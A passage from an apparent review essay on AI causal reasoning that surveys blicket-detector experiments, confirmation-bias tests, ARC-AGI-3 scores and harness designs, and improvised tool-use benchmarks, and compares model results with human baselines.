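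Zhao and colleagues make similar criticisms of causal reasoning benchmarks in general. Many use multiple-choice questions that allow shortcuts, and many score only the final answer, so a model can answer correctly without reasoning correctly. They also report that GPT models have tended to infer causal links where there are none, whereas Qwen models often do not infer links that the text supports. A test in which most of the correct answers are "yes" would favour models that infer too many links, regardless of how well they understand causes.

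### Answering a question and choosing an action

All the benchmarks Zhao and colleagues list measure causal ability by itself, not how much it improves decisions. ACED comes closer to measuring this, because it gives the same models two kinds of task. In the first, a model can collect data over four turns before it lists the causes of something or picks, say, a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. In the second, it has to repair a failing system that has about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, using at most 15 experiments. A repair counts only if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model's account of the cause is mostly right.

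| Model | Questions right, when allowed to run code | Repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 32% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the questions, but Astra repaired far more systems. The questions alone would not have revealed this difference. However, besides requiring the model to act, a repair required it to work out what to investigate, whereas each question specified which effect mattered. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random so that knowing about greenhouses would not help.

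*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, using video instead of text. Sixteen models watched recordings of household tasks in which something had gone wrong or another person had interfered. At 151 points, each model had to choose the next action from four options. In a separate question, the model was told the right action and had to say which earlier event had made it necessary.

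Models that identified the event chose the right action 33.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for models that did not. Identifying the cause, as measured here, made no detectable difference. But naming the right action may have revealed the cause. A model told that the next step is to wipe the table can look for a spill, even if it could not have inferred from the spill that the table needed wiping. The two questions may therefore be less closely matched than they seem.

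A further experiment with six of the models helps show what they lacked. A written log of the completed actions raised their accuracy by only 1.6 points, but adding the causes and consequences of past events raised it by another 13 points. Cai and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the study, to consider whether past events had changed the situation before choosing. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 55% with no new information. Two weaker models showed no clear gain. At least one model, then, could work out more about the consequences of events than it normally used.

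Two studies of simpler knowledge suggest the same thing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a 2026 study of agents in text-based grid worlds, concludes that some failures come from how an agent turns information into action, not from missing information. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested fast models that could read the relevant facts from a record of events, but two of them chose the right action only about 80% of the time. Adding a list of the correct facts raised this to 97%, while adding the same amount of irrelevant text lowered it. Gemma, another of the models, chose correctly 99% of the time from the record alone, so the gap is not inevitable.

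## Experiments in which the model must find a hidden cause

Written tests usually supply the facts a model needs, but an improviser often has to discover them by trying things. Gopnik and a fellow psychologist, David Sobel, introduced a simple way to study this in 2000. Their "blicket detector" lights up when somebody puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Nobody can recognise a blicket by looking. The machine needs only one blicket to light up under an any-one rule, but needs every blicket on it at once under an all-together rule. The player tries different objects, then says which are blickets and, in most versions, which rule the machine follows.

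### A case with three objects

Suppose the player knows that exactly two of the objects A, B and C are blickets. That leaves six possibilities:

| Blickets | Rule | A alone | A and B | B alone | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | any one | on | on | on | on |
| A, C | any one | on | on | off | on |
| B, C | any one | off | on | on | on |
| A, B | all together | off | on | off | on |
| A, C | all together | off | off | off | on |
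| B, C | all together | off | off | off | on |

The player tries A alone and the machine stays dark, which rules out the top two rows. A and B together then light it, which rules out the bottom two. So either B and C are blickets and any one is enough, or A and B are blickets and the machine needs both. Trying B alone shows which rule holds, because B lights the machine only if one blicket is enough. Adding C to A and B wastes a turn, since the light stays on either way. A player who stops before trying B alone, and concludes that B must have lit the machine by itself, has assumed the any-one rule.

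The most obvious strategy, testing each object alone, also works much better under the any-one rule than under the all-together rule. Suppose two of four objects are blickets, but the player doesn't know how many there are. Four tests identify both blickets under the any-one rule. Under the all-together rule, the machine stays dark every time, and 11 sets of objects could still be the blickets.

### How often models solve it

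GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game with up to 32 moves. They tested models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and QwQ with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The models did worse with eight objects, and generally worse under the all-together rule. A program that always chose the most informative move found the blickets every time and needed about as many moves under either rule, so the models' trouble with the all-together rule came largely from how they played.

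Newer models do better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a game with four objects. Two of the objects were blickets, renamed "nexioms". Each model played 24 times under each rule, and 102 adults played once each, half under each rule. An answer counted only if it named both the right objects and the right rule.

| | Any-one rule | All-together rule | Average tests in successful all-together games |
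|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under the harder rule and used slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the "top humans", a group no model could have beaten because they define it as people who got everything right. Each model's 24 games used only six arrangements of blickets, four times each.

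*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every game of the ordinary kind, even with five objects. The instructions described both rules in advance, so the model already knew that the machine might need several objects at once. It therefore had less to discover than the models in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, which were told only that the rule was hidden.

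### Choosing an informative test

A model can try many combinations and learn little from them. In the eight-object games, GX-Chen and colleagues found that accuracy correlated more strongly with how far a model's moves narrowed down the possibilities (rank correlation 0.76) than with how many different combinations it tried (0.33). Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes narrowed the possibilities more slowly than a player moving at random.

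One likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Someone who suspects the numbers must rise by two might try 10, 12, 14 and 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so trying 1, 5, 20 would also get a "yes" and show that the guess is too narrow.

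Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested 11 models on a version of this game with new rules, counting Qwen3 models separately with reasoning on and off. Each model played 80 games and could make up to 45 guesses and tests in each. All 11 mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and between 12% and 42% of their tests used triples that didn't. Success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that tested against their guesses more often tended to succeed more often. But confirmation bias can't explain all of the differences, because turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% even though it tested against its guesses much less often.

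Two instructions psychologists designed for people reduced the bias. One was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. With these instructions, the average success of the reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%, while results for the other models were mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on tests those models had chosen when told to think in opposites. The trained models did better at the number game without the instruction. They also improved on a set of 192 blicket games, though less than when given the instruction directly.

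Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that fits a guess can still refute it. In the three-object case, a player who guesses that B and C are blickets under the any-one rule expects B alone to light the machine. Their measure would count testing B alone as confirming, even though the result separates the two rules. A model that rarely tests against its guess may be testing badly, but a better way to judge a test is by whether the remaining possibilities predict different results.

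People do benefit from choosing their own tests. Samiei and colleagues also had 102 adults watch another person's tests, and another 102 propose tests but see the results of someone else's. Under the all-together rule, 69% of those who played the game identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw someone else's results. The mismatched results may have confused the last group, but proposing tests did not help by itself.

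The experiment by Samiei and colleagues can't establish their further claim that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, because the models played only the version in which they chose. GX-Chen and colleagues come closer to comparing models' results with and without their own choice of tests. They gave several models a record of either GPT-4o's moves or the ideal program's moves. Under the all-together rule, every model answered better with the ideal program's record, so poor choice of tests was reducing these models' accuracy.

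### Drawing the right conclusion

The ideal program's record left only one possible answer, so any remaining mistakes came from misinterpreting the evidence. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score under the all-together rule with eight objects. GPT-4o still did worse under the all-together rule than under the any-one rule.

GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar preference when the evidence was ambiguous. They repeated an experiment in which participants first see that a machine needs two particular objects together to light up, and then see new objects tested on it. The machine stays dark with A alone or B alone and lights up with A and C together, but nobody tries C alone. If the machine still needs more than one object, A is a blicket. Four-year-olds tended to conclude that A was a blicket, while adults and most of the models tended to treat C as the only cause.

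GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models picked up this bias from text written by adults, which is plausible, although they did not examine the training data. Expecting a single cause is often sensible, but it is a mistake for a player to keep expecting one after seeing a machine that needs two.

Despite the bias, models could represent the all-together rule. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model list many hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, it did as well under the all-together rule as under the any-one rule.

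More recent evidence suggests that models interpret clean experiments well but do worse when they must detect a flaw in the data. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data and asked it to find the direct causes of an outcome. When each experiment changed one variable and held the others fixed, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the other variables were free to change too, it succeeded in nine. In those experiments, a variable that affects the outcome only through another variable can look like a direct cause.

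### Giving up a wrong set of hypotheses

An improviser may also have to recognise that none of the explanations it is considering is right. To study this, Alderete and colleagues secretly changed the rule after the machine had lit up a set number of times. For example, A and B together might stop lighting the machine, which would then need C, D and E. They ran 1,085 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 across this and other versions of the task.

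They compared the model alone with two kinds of supporting software. One gave it a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the answer. The other added monitors, in which a smaller model read the recent moves and looked for signs such as a reliable rule that had stopped working. If the signs were strong enough, the software notified the main model that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for investigating it. Each set-up had 50 trials in the hardest version:

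| | Right overall | Answered just after triggering the change | Right, among trials with evidence of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 14% | 73% |
| With the plan | 68% | 28% | 94% |
| With the plan and monitors | 90% | 6% | 95% |

The plan helped the model work out the new rule, but it also led the model to trigger the change more often and then answer too soon. Adding monitors mostly removed that problem. According to Alderete and colleagues, the agents that answered too soon had seen no evidence of the change. If so, those answers were not failures of reasoning, and it is unclear what a monitor for broken rules could have detected.

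The model alone was fairly good at giving up a rule that had stopped working. In an easier version, where C alone lit the machine after the change, it was right in 79 of the 81 trials in which it saw evidence of the new rule. In the harder version, all eight of its wrong answers in trials with that evidence named all five objects, so it had dropped the old rule but had not narrowed down the new one.

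The model had more trouble when the instructions didn't mention the kind of rule involved. In one version with four objects, the machine lit up only if the player placed the blickets in the right order. The model solved 20% of these games alone and 30% with the plan and monitors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another version, the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time. All three set-ups were right in 73% to 77% of trials, even though a monitor usually detected the inconsistency. Repeating a test helps here, because the right objects would fail to light the machine three times in a row less than 3% of the time.

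The monitors also relied on ideas from people. Alderete and colleagues, who work at the company Amigo AI, wrote the possible kinds of surprise into the software beforehand and refined the software and the task together over many runs. An improviser in a new situation would have to think of the missing possibility on its own.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a pool of candidate models of an environment and uses Bayes' rule to update how likely each one is. Bayes' rule can't add a candidate to the pool, so when the existing ones predict badly, the system uses a language model to propose new ones.

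### When tests are expensive or misleading

In most blicket games, there are only a few objects and a fixed rule, testing carries no penalty, and repeating a test always gives the same result. Researchers have also published descriptions of the task for over 25 years, so a model may have read how to solve it, and renaming the objects "nexioms" leaves the puzzle the same.

Liu and colleagues removed several of these advantages. Their test systems have randomly named variables and noisy results, and every observation or experiment uses up part of a budget. GPT-6 Astra stood out in 6,727 trials with 13 models. Without being told to, it ran controlled experiments, which vary one candidate cause and hold the others fixed. In one comparison, it found exactly the right causes every time. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted but succeeded only 60% and 53% of the time.

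Most of the other models rarely ran controlled experiments. Giving one agent 125 times the budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mainly because it tested more variables, but it still hardly ever held the others fixed. Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a written five-step procedure, and they then succeeded 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors in their simpler systems to how models designed their tests. That figure may understate problems with interpretation, because they assign each error to the earliest step that failed, and a model that never tests a variable has no result to misread. But the figure and Sonnet 4.6's results on ready-made data together suggest that most recent models are still worse at choosing tests than at interpreting results, with GPT-6 Astra a clear exception.

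Their systems contain no hidden variables. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on scenarios that do contain them. The agent designs a drone and can send out 200 of them in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Most of the drones that return therefore have damaged antennas, and an agent could wrongly conclude that it should strengthen the antenna.

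The best model's designs survived 68% of the time on average, compared with 52% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Model judges gave credit for identifying the causal mechanism in only 5% to 7% of sessions. In about a tenth of the antenna sessions, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a stronger one. In one of these sessions, 70% of Claude Opus 4.5's drones had survived with the weaker antenna. Noise, rather than a failure to learn from tests, could explain why an agent abandons a good design. If it splits its drones evenly into ten batches, the survival rate in each has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a result of 70% in one batch and 60% in the next gives it little reason to prefer either design.

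## Unfamiliar games with no instructions

Players of a blicket game know that they have to light up a machine and that some of the objects will do it. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 original games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, are given neither the rules nor the goal. To win, an agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what to aim for, and get there without a prepared plan.

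### How the games work

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though each game uses only some of these controls. In a game called cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what these keys do and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects can collide and that some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones.

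About ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Some games were much harder than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 8 of 11 people finished cd82, 3 of 10 finished ka59, and 2 of 14 finished bp35.

The score for a level compares the player's actions with the median for people who completed that level:

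level score = (median person's actions ÷ player's actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the median, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more. An agent gets a little extra credit for beating the median, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

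The median leaves out everyone who got stuck on the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Because moves are scarce, the scoring favours an agent that can predict what a move will do over one that tries everything. But an agent can still score some points by searching. The winning entry in a 2025 trial contest was a small network that learned which actions would change the image. It had no information about goals, yet it scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

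The ARC Prize Foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for its contest. A high score on the public games is weak evidence by itself, because people can study those games while they build a system. To make this point, the foundation released a program that has no causal model but scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves.

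### From below 1% to nearly 100%

A language model needs software called a harness to play. The harness shows it each new grid, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness provides no tools. It tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

With this harness, the best score on the semi-private games in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record 1.5% in June. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model later that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

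Astra did far better with another harness, which preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games for different amounts of reasoning before each reply:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
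| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. The thinking is still expensive, at about $340 a game for the run that scored 99.9%, compared with about $13 to have a person attempt one.

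*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had since scored 100% with its reasoning preserved. The company Tufa Labs won the contest on the fully private games with an entry that scored 72.56% and can run offline. Contest entrants build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so this result is better evidence of what engineers can achieve on such games than of how a general-purpose model copes with something new.

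General-purpose models may have had relevant practice too. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on its previous benchmark, the model used the benchmark's own number codes for colours, which the prompt never mentioned. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on similar puzzles. A developer could also generate thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games for a model to practise on. The model would still have to find the rules of each new game, but unlike the human testers, it would have practised looking for rules in coloured grids.

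### Wrong theories in earlier replays

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* finds that the models usually noticed what an action did, but their most common failure was not turning that observation into a rule they could use.

In the game cd82, Opus learned by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it could reproduce the target pattern by turning the container the right way and then dipping it. It scored 0% on the game, which most of the human testers finished. Opus knew what each key did separately, but to solve the game it also had to understand how rotating the container changed the effect of dipping it, and to recognise the pattern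 in the corner as a goal.

Opus came closer in the game cn04. By move 23 it had found that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the aim, and by move 60 it was treating an irrelevant change in the top row as a sign of progress.

The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour. It mistook ls20, which is about combinations of keys, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout. Using familiar cases is often a sensible way to improvise, but here a superficial likeness led GPT-5.5 to waste moves testing the wrong ideas. LeConte made roughly the same mistake when he judged flying machines by the weight of birds.

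A model could win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported the character it was controlling. That theory was good enough for the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing. There, Opus worked from the theory that clicking each target would fill it, and it never recovered from this mistake.

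The score for that first level would not have revealed the mistake. Opus scored 2.04% for the whole game, and the first of seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, which implies that the median successful person needed about 28 actions. Opus needed only about a third more. Under Richens and Everitt's theorem, success across many changes implies a causal model, and ka59 illustrates why one success is not enough. A player with a false theory can win the first level, but is less likely to keep winning as each new level depends on more of the real mechanics.

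A correct discovery also did not guarantee success. In a game called ar25, Opus recognised by its fourth move that objects moved as mirror images, and won the first level. In the second, it discovered that it could move the mirror line, but then began to imagine rules about punching holes.

GPT-5.5 failed differently. In ar25 it also named the mirror effect, but it kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing and considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In ka59 it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but didn't act on this. ARC Prize concludes that Opus settled on theories too readily, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on one at all.

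Coding agents made these diagnoses by comparing each replay with a written solution, and people then checked the findings. The diagnoses probably identify the models' mistakes correctly, but the causes are less certain, because the harness may have produced some of GPT-5.5's indecision by discarding its earlier reasoning.

### Rules in Astra's notes

Astra's notes link interventions to their effects, which the earlier models mostly failed to do. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to rotate coloured mechanisms or change their length. Astra recorded the controls as "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", where each entry gives an effect and, in brackets, the cell to click to produce it.

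Astra then wrote its plan in the same shorthand: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The plan uses what the controls do to decide what to do next, which is the step Opus missed in cd82. In another game, wa30, Astra tracked the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

The harness shows Astra a grid of colours, and Astra itself chose to describe s5i5 in terms of lengths and rotations. The proofs about capable agents assume a fixed list of variables, but Astra built its own list for each game, at least when it could form the variables from familiar ideas such as length and position.

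Claude Opus 5 wrote this way before Astra did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do before. ARC Prize found similar notes from other models but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense.

A model can write a correct rule and then fail to use it, so the notes alone don't prove that Astra had usable causal structure. An experimenter could test this by swapping the coordinates of two controls in the notes and seeing whether Astra clicked the wrong one, but ARC Prize reports no such test. The two harnesses provide some indirect evidence. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% with one and 99.9% with the other, which preserved its reasoning and summarised its history. Astra must therefore have relied on some of what it retained, although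 this could include plans and past observations as well as rules.

### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI had already found that memory made a large difference. Its researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on small puzzles when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They looked at the runs and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

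The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the limit leaves room for at most about 42 grids. A player that took 37 moves to finish the first level, as Opus did in ka59, would start to lose the record of those moves early in the second. If the harness treated the earlier models the same way, some of their failures to carry a lesson forward may have occurred because the relevant messages had been dropped.

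OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and old messages summarised instead of deleted. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

Both figures are for the public games, whereas Sol's 7.8% is for the harder semi-private ones. News reports compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which also came from the semi-private games, so their comparison doesn't show that Sol was better.

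Chollet replied that he objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or built with knowledge of its format, but not to general settings that every customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also quotes him as accepting that companies may use different settings, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results with both harnesses, but still believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the standard one by deciding for itself what to write down.

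Testing a model while discarding its reasoning after each move is reasonable, but it measures note-taking as well as causal reasoning. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. The harness that preserves reasoning therefore gives a fairer comparison with people when testing whether an AI system can form a causal model of a new game.

Astra's scores with the standard harness fit this explanation. It scored 35.2% with no private reasoning but only 17.5% with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little in private loses those thoughts. When the harness kept everything, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference.

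### Making the model write the game as a program

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. One called Schema makes a model describe the grid as objects, variables and relations, then write a program that predicts how each action changes them. The model tests the program against the moves it has made and corrects it where the predictions are wrong. It can then try plans in the program without using moves in the real game.

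A program like this is a world model in the strict sense. When the system takes its plan from the program, it is clearly using its causal model to choose what to do.

Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its developers' announcement, as quoted by the commenter westurner on a discussion site. When a game scored below 80, the developers reran it with a stronger model, or with more reasoning in Sol's case, and kept the better result. Even so, this is a large improvement for Opus 4.8, which had scored only 4.9% on the same games with the standard harness. Several other groups have built similar systems, including the one described in *Tycho* (2026).

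Schema's results don't show which part of its design mattered. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) separated the parts by comparing four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The simplest version had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to write the game as a program. The third also received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules. The last had to make its program reproduce every recorded observation exactly, and received ready-made software for checking this. All four could save files and run Python, so even the simplest version could write short scripts.

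Rodionov ran each version once on every public game with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The version with the checked program always came first, though sometimes only narrowly, and it used considerably more resources. Writing a program without checking it did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the version that kept only a description in words did better than the one with the unchecked program at both levels of effort. Switching to a better model or allowing more reasoning often made more difference than changing the version.

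Later runs with GPT-5.6 Sol make it possible to compare several set-ups for the same model on the same 25 public games:

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov's agent with a checked program | about 99% |

Rodionov's agent that described the game in words also finished every level at maximum effort, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So Sol did not need to write a complete program of the game. But it had files, Python and up to 1,500 actions per level, and some of these advantages probably explain why it did so much better than in OpenAI's test. Rodionov points out that Sol is newer than the public games, so they may have been in its training data.

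Rodionov's results show that a capable agent doesn't have to write its model of the game as a program. They don't show that an agent can win without a causal model, because a description in words is still a model.

A program can also pass a check against every past move and still be wrong about what comes next. Opus's theory about teleporting in ka59 might have passed such a check if no move in the first level had contradicted it. Rodionov's last version included a tool that compares each prediction with the result during play and abandons the plan at the first mismatch, though no prompt told the agent to use it. An agent with that tool could discover that a theory was false soon after it stopped working.

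### Whether the model or the software has the causal knowledge

These results have led to two opposing readings. NVIDIA (2026) says that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and concludes that system design, as well as the model's ability, can improve performance at the frontier. The 30% is ARC Prize's figure for the semi-private games with the standard harness, so the comparison is fair only if AVO played the same games.

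The ARC Prize Foundation argues that a model's score with a harness may reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers rather than that of the model. It hired researchers to build harnesses, showed them only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to search its record of past moves. It raised Opus's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 Opus scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't transfer reliably to unfamiliar games, so scores achieved with them are a poor measure of general ability.

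The tr87 result also shows that Opus 4.6's score of 0% greatly understated what it could do. The designers of the Duke harness had not seen tr87, so the harness did not contain the game's rules. Opus must have worked them out, with help from software that made its history easier to search, although the same software did not help it in bp35.

Harnesses differ in how much of the solution they supply. A program that replays human moves supplies all of it. A harness that preserves reasoning supplies no causal knowledge, because everything it stores comes from the model. Schema is in between. It supplies a method that people designed for the model to follow, but not the rules of any game. The model writes down how things work, tests that against experience, and plans with the result.

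A system that includes such a harness can have usable causal structure even if the model alone wouldn't have built it. The whole system's ability determines whether an agent can improvise, but an assessment of what the language model has learned should take into account that the method came from outside. The experiments with hidden causes raised the same issue, since some models ran controlled experiments only when they had a written procedure.

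Newer models seem to need less of this help. ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code, and Astra wrote tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is much like the method Schema imposes. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games without any tools, and close to 100% when the harness only let it keep its reasoning. The best explanation is that Astra can form and use causal models of these games itself, if it can remember them.

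### Deterministic games with a fixed goal

ARC Prize reaches a similar conclusion. It says ARC-AGI-3 required AI "to efficiently synthesize causal world models" and to achieve goals without specific instructions, and that "Astra clears this bar". It does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

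It also points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a surprising outcome is never due to chance. Nothing changes unless the player acts, and the kind of confounding found in the server logs can't arise. The player can often undo a mistake by using up a move. At least two people solved each game in under half an hour, using a handful of controls that the player knows about from the start.

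An improviser outside these games often has none of these advantages. Astra itself did much less well at repairing the failing systems in ACED.

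## Improvised use of objects as tools

The games in ARC-AGI-3 give a player a fixed set of controls, but someone improvising with the objects at hand has no fixed set of options, because almost any object has uses that its makers never considered. Researchers have studied this kind of improvisation using written problems, text games and real robots.

### A remote control under the sofa

*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a person whose TV remote has fallen under the sofa, out of reach. A book is too short, a chair won't fit through the gap, and a crowbar is too heavy to handle. A belt is long, thin and light, but it bends, so pushing one end hardly moves the other. A selfie stick or a rolling pin might work.

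Which properties matter also depends on what the person does with the tool. A straight stick can sweep the remote out sideways, but pulling it straight back requires a stick with a bent end. The bend makes no difference if the person uses the stick to hold down papers. A good answer therefore connects a property of the object to an action, and the action to its effect on the remote. The object's colour and intended purpose affect neither step.

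### Early models and impossible steps

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,683 written problems of this sort. They don't follow Sarathy and Scheutz's formal definition of a MacGyver problem, despite the shared name. GPT-4 wrote the problems, then made them harder by ruling out the obvious solution and adding unhelpful objects. People checked the results and judged 377 of the problems unsolvable.

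In one problem, the solver must heat leftover pizza in a hotel room using items that include an iron, an electric kettle and foil, without letting the iron touch the pizza. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and steaming it with the kettle. A person suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it, which is quicker and works because foil lets heat through while keeping the iron off the food.

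On a sample of 323 problems, most of the language models answered correctly 35% to 42% of the time, while a randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65% of the time. GPT-4 did better than most of the models but worse than people, largely because it kept proposing solutions to problems that had none. It was slightly better than the average person at finding workable solutions, though these were often inefficient. Recognising that none of the available objects will work also takes causal knowledge, and an improviser without that knowledge will waste time or break things.

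Tian and colleagues sorted the errors in 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions. In 42% of the errors, GPT-4 used a tool in a way that was physically impossible or unsuitable, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. In another 17% it used tools that weren't available, and in 11% it made spatial errors, such as putting a shoebox inside a DVD case. Prompting GPT-4 to check whether each step was feasible and revise its answer cut the share of unworkable solutions by about 10 percentage points, so the model evidently had enough information to avoid some of these mistakes.

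### Naming the part that does the work

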